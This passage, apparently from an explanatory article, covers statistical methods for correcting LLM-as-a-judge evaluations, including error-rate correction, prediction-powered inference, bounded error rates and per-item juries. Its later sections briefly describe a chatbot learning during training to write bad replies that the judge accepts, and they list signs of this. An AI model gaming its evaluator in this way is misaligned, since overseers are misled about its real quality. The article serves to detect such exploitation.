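The estimated share of good replies is therefore 58 percent. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

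The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The corrected figure would be 92 percent if the judge accepted 80 percent of replies, and 25 percent if it accepted 40 percent. A 6-point rise in the judge's acceptance rate corresponds to a 10-point rise in the share of good replies, so the judge understates differences between chatbots.

The denominator, 0.60, measures how well the judge separates good replies from bad ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gap. If 95 percent of replies are good, a judge that accepts everything is right 95 percent of the time, but its gap is zero.

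### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected figure:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − g)² × f(1 − f)/m_bad + g² × s(1 − s)/m_good] / (s − f)²

Here, a is the judge's overall acceptance rate on n replies, s is its acceptance rate for good replies, and f is its rate for bad ones. The audit set contains m_good good replies and m_bad bad ones.

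Suppose the judge scores 10,000 replies and people label a random 200 others, of which about 117 are good and 83 bad. If the team treated the judge's error rates as exact, the 95 percent margin of error for the share of good replies would be 1.6 points. Including the uncertainty in those rates raises the margin to 9.2 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 49 to 67 percent. Running the judge on a million replies would reduce the margin only to 9.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

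The 200 labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points. The correction gives a wider margin because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores the share of good replies among them. For the same reason, it still works if that share differs between the audit set and the new conversations.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a smaller variance than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies has to be right more than about 85 percent of the time, and even then the correction helps only when neither kind of reply is too rare. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous replies. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

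### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also uses the share of good replies in the audit set. A later version, PPI++, computes

estimate = people's rate on the audit set + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the audit set)

Suppose people accept 55 percent of the audit replies, while the judge accepts 57 percent of the same replies and 60 percent of the full set. By chance, the audit set probably contains a slightly smaller share of good replies than the full set, so the estimate should be higher than 55 percent. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives an estimate of 58 percent. PPI++ lowers λ if the judge's verdicts correlate poorly with people's. For this judge, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 56.8 percent.

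| Method, with the same 200 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction for error rates | 9.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ with 10,000 model judgments | 5.5 points |

With human labels alone, a margin of 5.5 points would take about 311 items, so the judge saves 111 items, or about $1,730. This assumes the audit items are a random sample of the replies the team wants to measure. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people judge next, and it proposes a version for teams that choose comparisons as they go.

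Published savings are similar. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) report in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that in earlier studies the method rarely improved precision by more than 50 percent extra human labels would have, and never by as much as 100 percent extra would have. If the method is equivalent to 50 percent extra labels, a team needs a third fewer labels for the same precision.

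Refinements of prediction-powered inference can narrow its intervals further. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides the items into groups and estimates each one separately, which made the intervals considerably narrower. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), the intervals for one set of tasks were 85 percent as wide as those from human labels alone, compared with 91 to 93 percent for earlier versions. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a reduction to 85 percent means that about 28 percent fewer human labels are needed for the same width.

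### Error rates that change with the chatbot

Reusing a judge's old error rates would save labels, but the judge may assess one chatbot more accurately than another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

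| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | −0.9 | 14.9 |

In biology, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Using the same judge error rates for both models made Gemma look much worse than Qwen, and the 95 percent interval, from −49 to −19 points, excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval, from −64 to 53 points, was too wide to show which model was better. The PPI++ estimate put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's gap for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when the gap is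 small or differs between models.

During training, a chatbot can learn to write bad replies that the judge accepts, which changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge still accepts 85 percent of good replies, but its acceptance rate for bad replies rises from 25 to 40 percent and its overall acceptance rate rises from 60 to 67 percent. With the old error rates, the share of good replies would appear to have risen from 58 to 70 percent. With the new ones, it is (0.67 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40), or 60 percent. The team therefore needs new audit labels after each round, even if the judge hasn't changed.

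### Putting bounds on the error rates

With few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict these rates to bounds calculated from the human labels. They then choose the failure rate and permitted error rates that together make all the human and model labels most probable. If the judge catches 17 of 20 bad replies, for example, the default bounds allow a detection rate between 72 and 91 percent. More human labels tighten the bounds.

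The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe replies. Without grouping the items, its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true failure rate) was up to about 9 percent lower than that of other methods that didn't group them. When items were grouped by the judge's confidence, the error was up to about 30 percent lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

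Shen and colleagues did not report how many labels this would save. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as it roughly is for PPI++, the two results would mean needing about 9 and 30 percent fewer labels than the competing methods, which already save some.

Wrong bounds bias the result, however, and more data doesn't remove the bias if the bounds stay fixed. When bad replies are rare, the bound on false alarms matters most. If 5 percent of replies are bad, a one-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the result 19 times as much as the same error in the detection rate. The researchers' theory covers fixed error rates but not bounds calculated from labels that the method then reuses, so the evidence for using such bounds comes from experiments.

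### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the chatbot it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The main theorem has these conditions:

- Each reply is either good or bad, and the judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- People label a random sample of the replies.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot's replies are good.
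- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.

Under these conditions, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, ρ², is at most 0.5. The best unbiased method multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), so it can at most double that number, however many replies the judge scores.

For example, suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are good, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. It then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad replies. Even if it catches all 100 bad replies, it must also reject 100 good ones, so half its rejections are wrong. People still have to check a sample to learn what share of the rejections are correct. If the judge does catch every bad reply, 100 human labels combined with its judgments estimate the number of bad replies as precisely as 180 human labels alone.

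Experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons mostly stayed below the limit, even with some judges stronger than the models they evaluated. When judges answered yes or no, only leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B exceeded it. When they gave probabilities, one comparison between models closer in ability also slightly exceeded it.

A stronger judge raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, each human label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to twenty. A judge can be more accurate than the chatbot because checking is easier than answering. For example, checking a reply against a passage that a lawyer has selected is much easier than finding the right deadline in a country's tenancy law. Dorner and colleagues add that a specialised judge trained on plenty of data could also exceed the limit. Sampling by category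 might help too, although it rarely did in their tests on leading models.

The theorem applies to any imperfect judge, including crowdworkers. If psychiatrists' verdicts are the standard and crowdworkers agree with them no more often than the chatbot gives good replies, the crowdworkers' labels can at best halve the number of psychiatrists' labels needed. The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as the one with bounded error rates. It also concerns measuring a chatbot's average quality, so it doesn't limit the savings from choosing which training pairs people should label.

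### Choosing judges for each item

Some teams use a jury of several model judges. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at Wells Fargo that picks a new jury for each item. For each of ten models, they trained a small predictor to estimate how likely that model's score was to be close to a human score. The predictor uses features of the text, such as length, topic and reading difficulty. The system then chooses the models with the highest estimates and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable models.

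The researchers tested the method on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. They measured Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the scores rank items exactly as people do and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For whether answers were supported by their sources, the results were:

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jury chosen for each item | 0.68 |
| Fixed jury with weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
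| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |

The new method had the highest average in all six combinations of task and quality. But the jury became less reliable as answers grew longer and more complex, and its training carried over only partly to new subjects. Chatbot conversations vary more than either task, so a team would have to test the method on its own data.

The predictors also need a lot of human scores. Each combination of task and quality used about 4,100 to 9,200 labelled items, including those for tuning and testing. At $15.63 each, these would cost $64,000 to $144,000, which could be nearly as much as a full round of human comparisons. When the quality being scored was completeness, Li and colleagues had to make many of the labels artificially, by deleting sentences from good answers and giving the shortened versions lower scores. A fixed jury is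 a sensible first choice for a team with less data.

### Signs that a judge has gone wrong

The audit set and the fixed set help to distinguish a better chatbot from a faulty judge.

| Judge's scores for new replies | Judge's scores for the fixed set | People's ratings of new replies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Stay the same | Rise | The chatbot has improved |
| Rise | Stay the same | Stay the same | The chatbot is exploiting the judge |
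| Rise | Rise | Stay the same | The judge has become more lenient |
| Fall | Stay the same | Fall | The chatbot is worse or the requests are harder |

The second row is the pattern Gao and colleagues saw when a small reward model's score kept rising after the gold score had stopped. Random variation can hide this pattern in a small audit set. With 300 items per round, people's ratings can differ by about 8 points between two rounds by chance. If the judge's scores rise by 12 points and people's ratings don't rise, that is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a gap of 3 points isn't.

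Errors can also be concentrated in one language or subject. Suppose the judge matches people on 90 percent of English replies but 60 percent of Polish ones, and 5 percent of conversations are in Polish. Its overall agreement is still 88.5 percent. A random audit set of 300 would contain about 15 Polish replies, too few to measure the problem well. With 100 Polish replies, the audit could measure the judge's agreement in Polish to within about 10 points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) likewise found that judges whose confidence seemed accurate overall could be badly miscalibrated in a particular subject.

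In tests of voice assistants, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges differed most from people on safety measures. Most other scores stayed in a stable ratio to human scores, so a simple correction could work for them. The paper recommends having people check the safety measures and setting a separate correction for each subject and measure.

Another sign is how often people overrule the judge. The MedJUDGE framework suggests a formal review if they do so in more than 15 percent of cases. The judge in the running example misjudges 19 percent of replies, so it would need a review immediately. But when two people compared summaries for OpenAI, they disagreed 28 percent of the time, so on some tasks a human judge would exceed that limit too. A team should instead compare how often people overrule the model with how often they would overrule another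 person on the same items.

### When to return work to people

If an automated judge barely separates good replies from bad ones, its estimates aren't worth correcting. If it accepts 60 percent of good replies and 50 percent of bad ones, each percentage point of error in its acceptance rate becomes 10 points of error in the corrected estimate. Even PPI++ would save only about 1 percent of the human labels. People should judge the replies themselves until the team finds a better model or an easier question to ask it.

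People should take over from the automated judge when new kinds of requests appear, when the rules change, or when a new version of the judge does worse on the fixed set. On subjects where one mistake could seriously harm a user, good average agreement isn't enough, and people should check the judge's approvals as well as its rejections.

The team can often hand only the affected category back to people. If the judge fails on Polish replies, Polish speakers can label those while the judge continues with English ones. Meanwhile, the team can rewrite the judge's instructions, but it should test the new version on audit items it didn't use for the rewrite. It should also have the corrected judge relabel that category's old items, ask people to check a sample of the new labels, and retrain the reward model before the next round.
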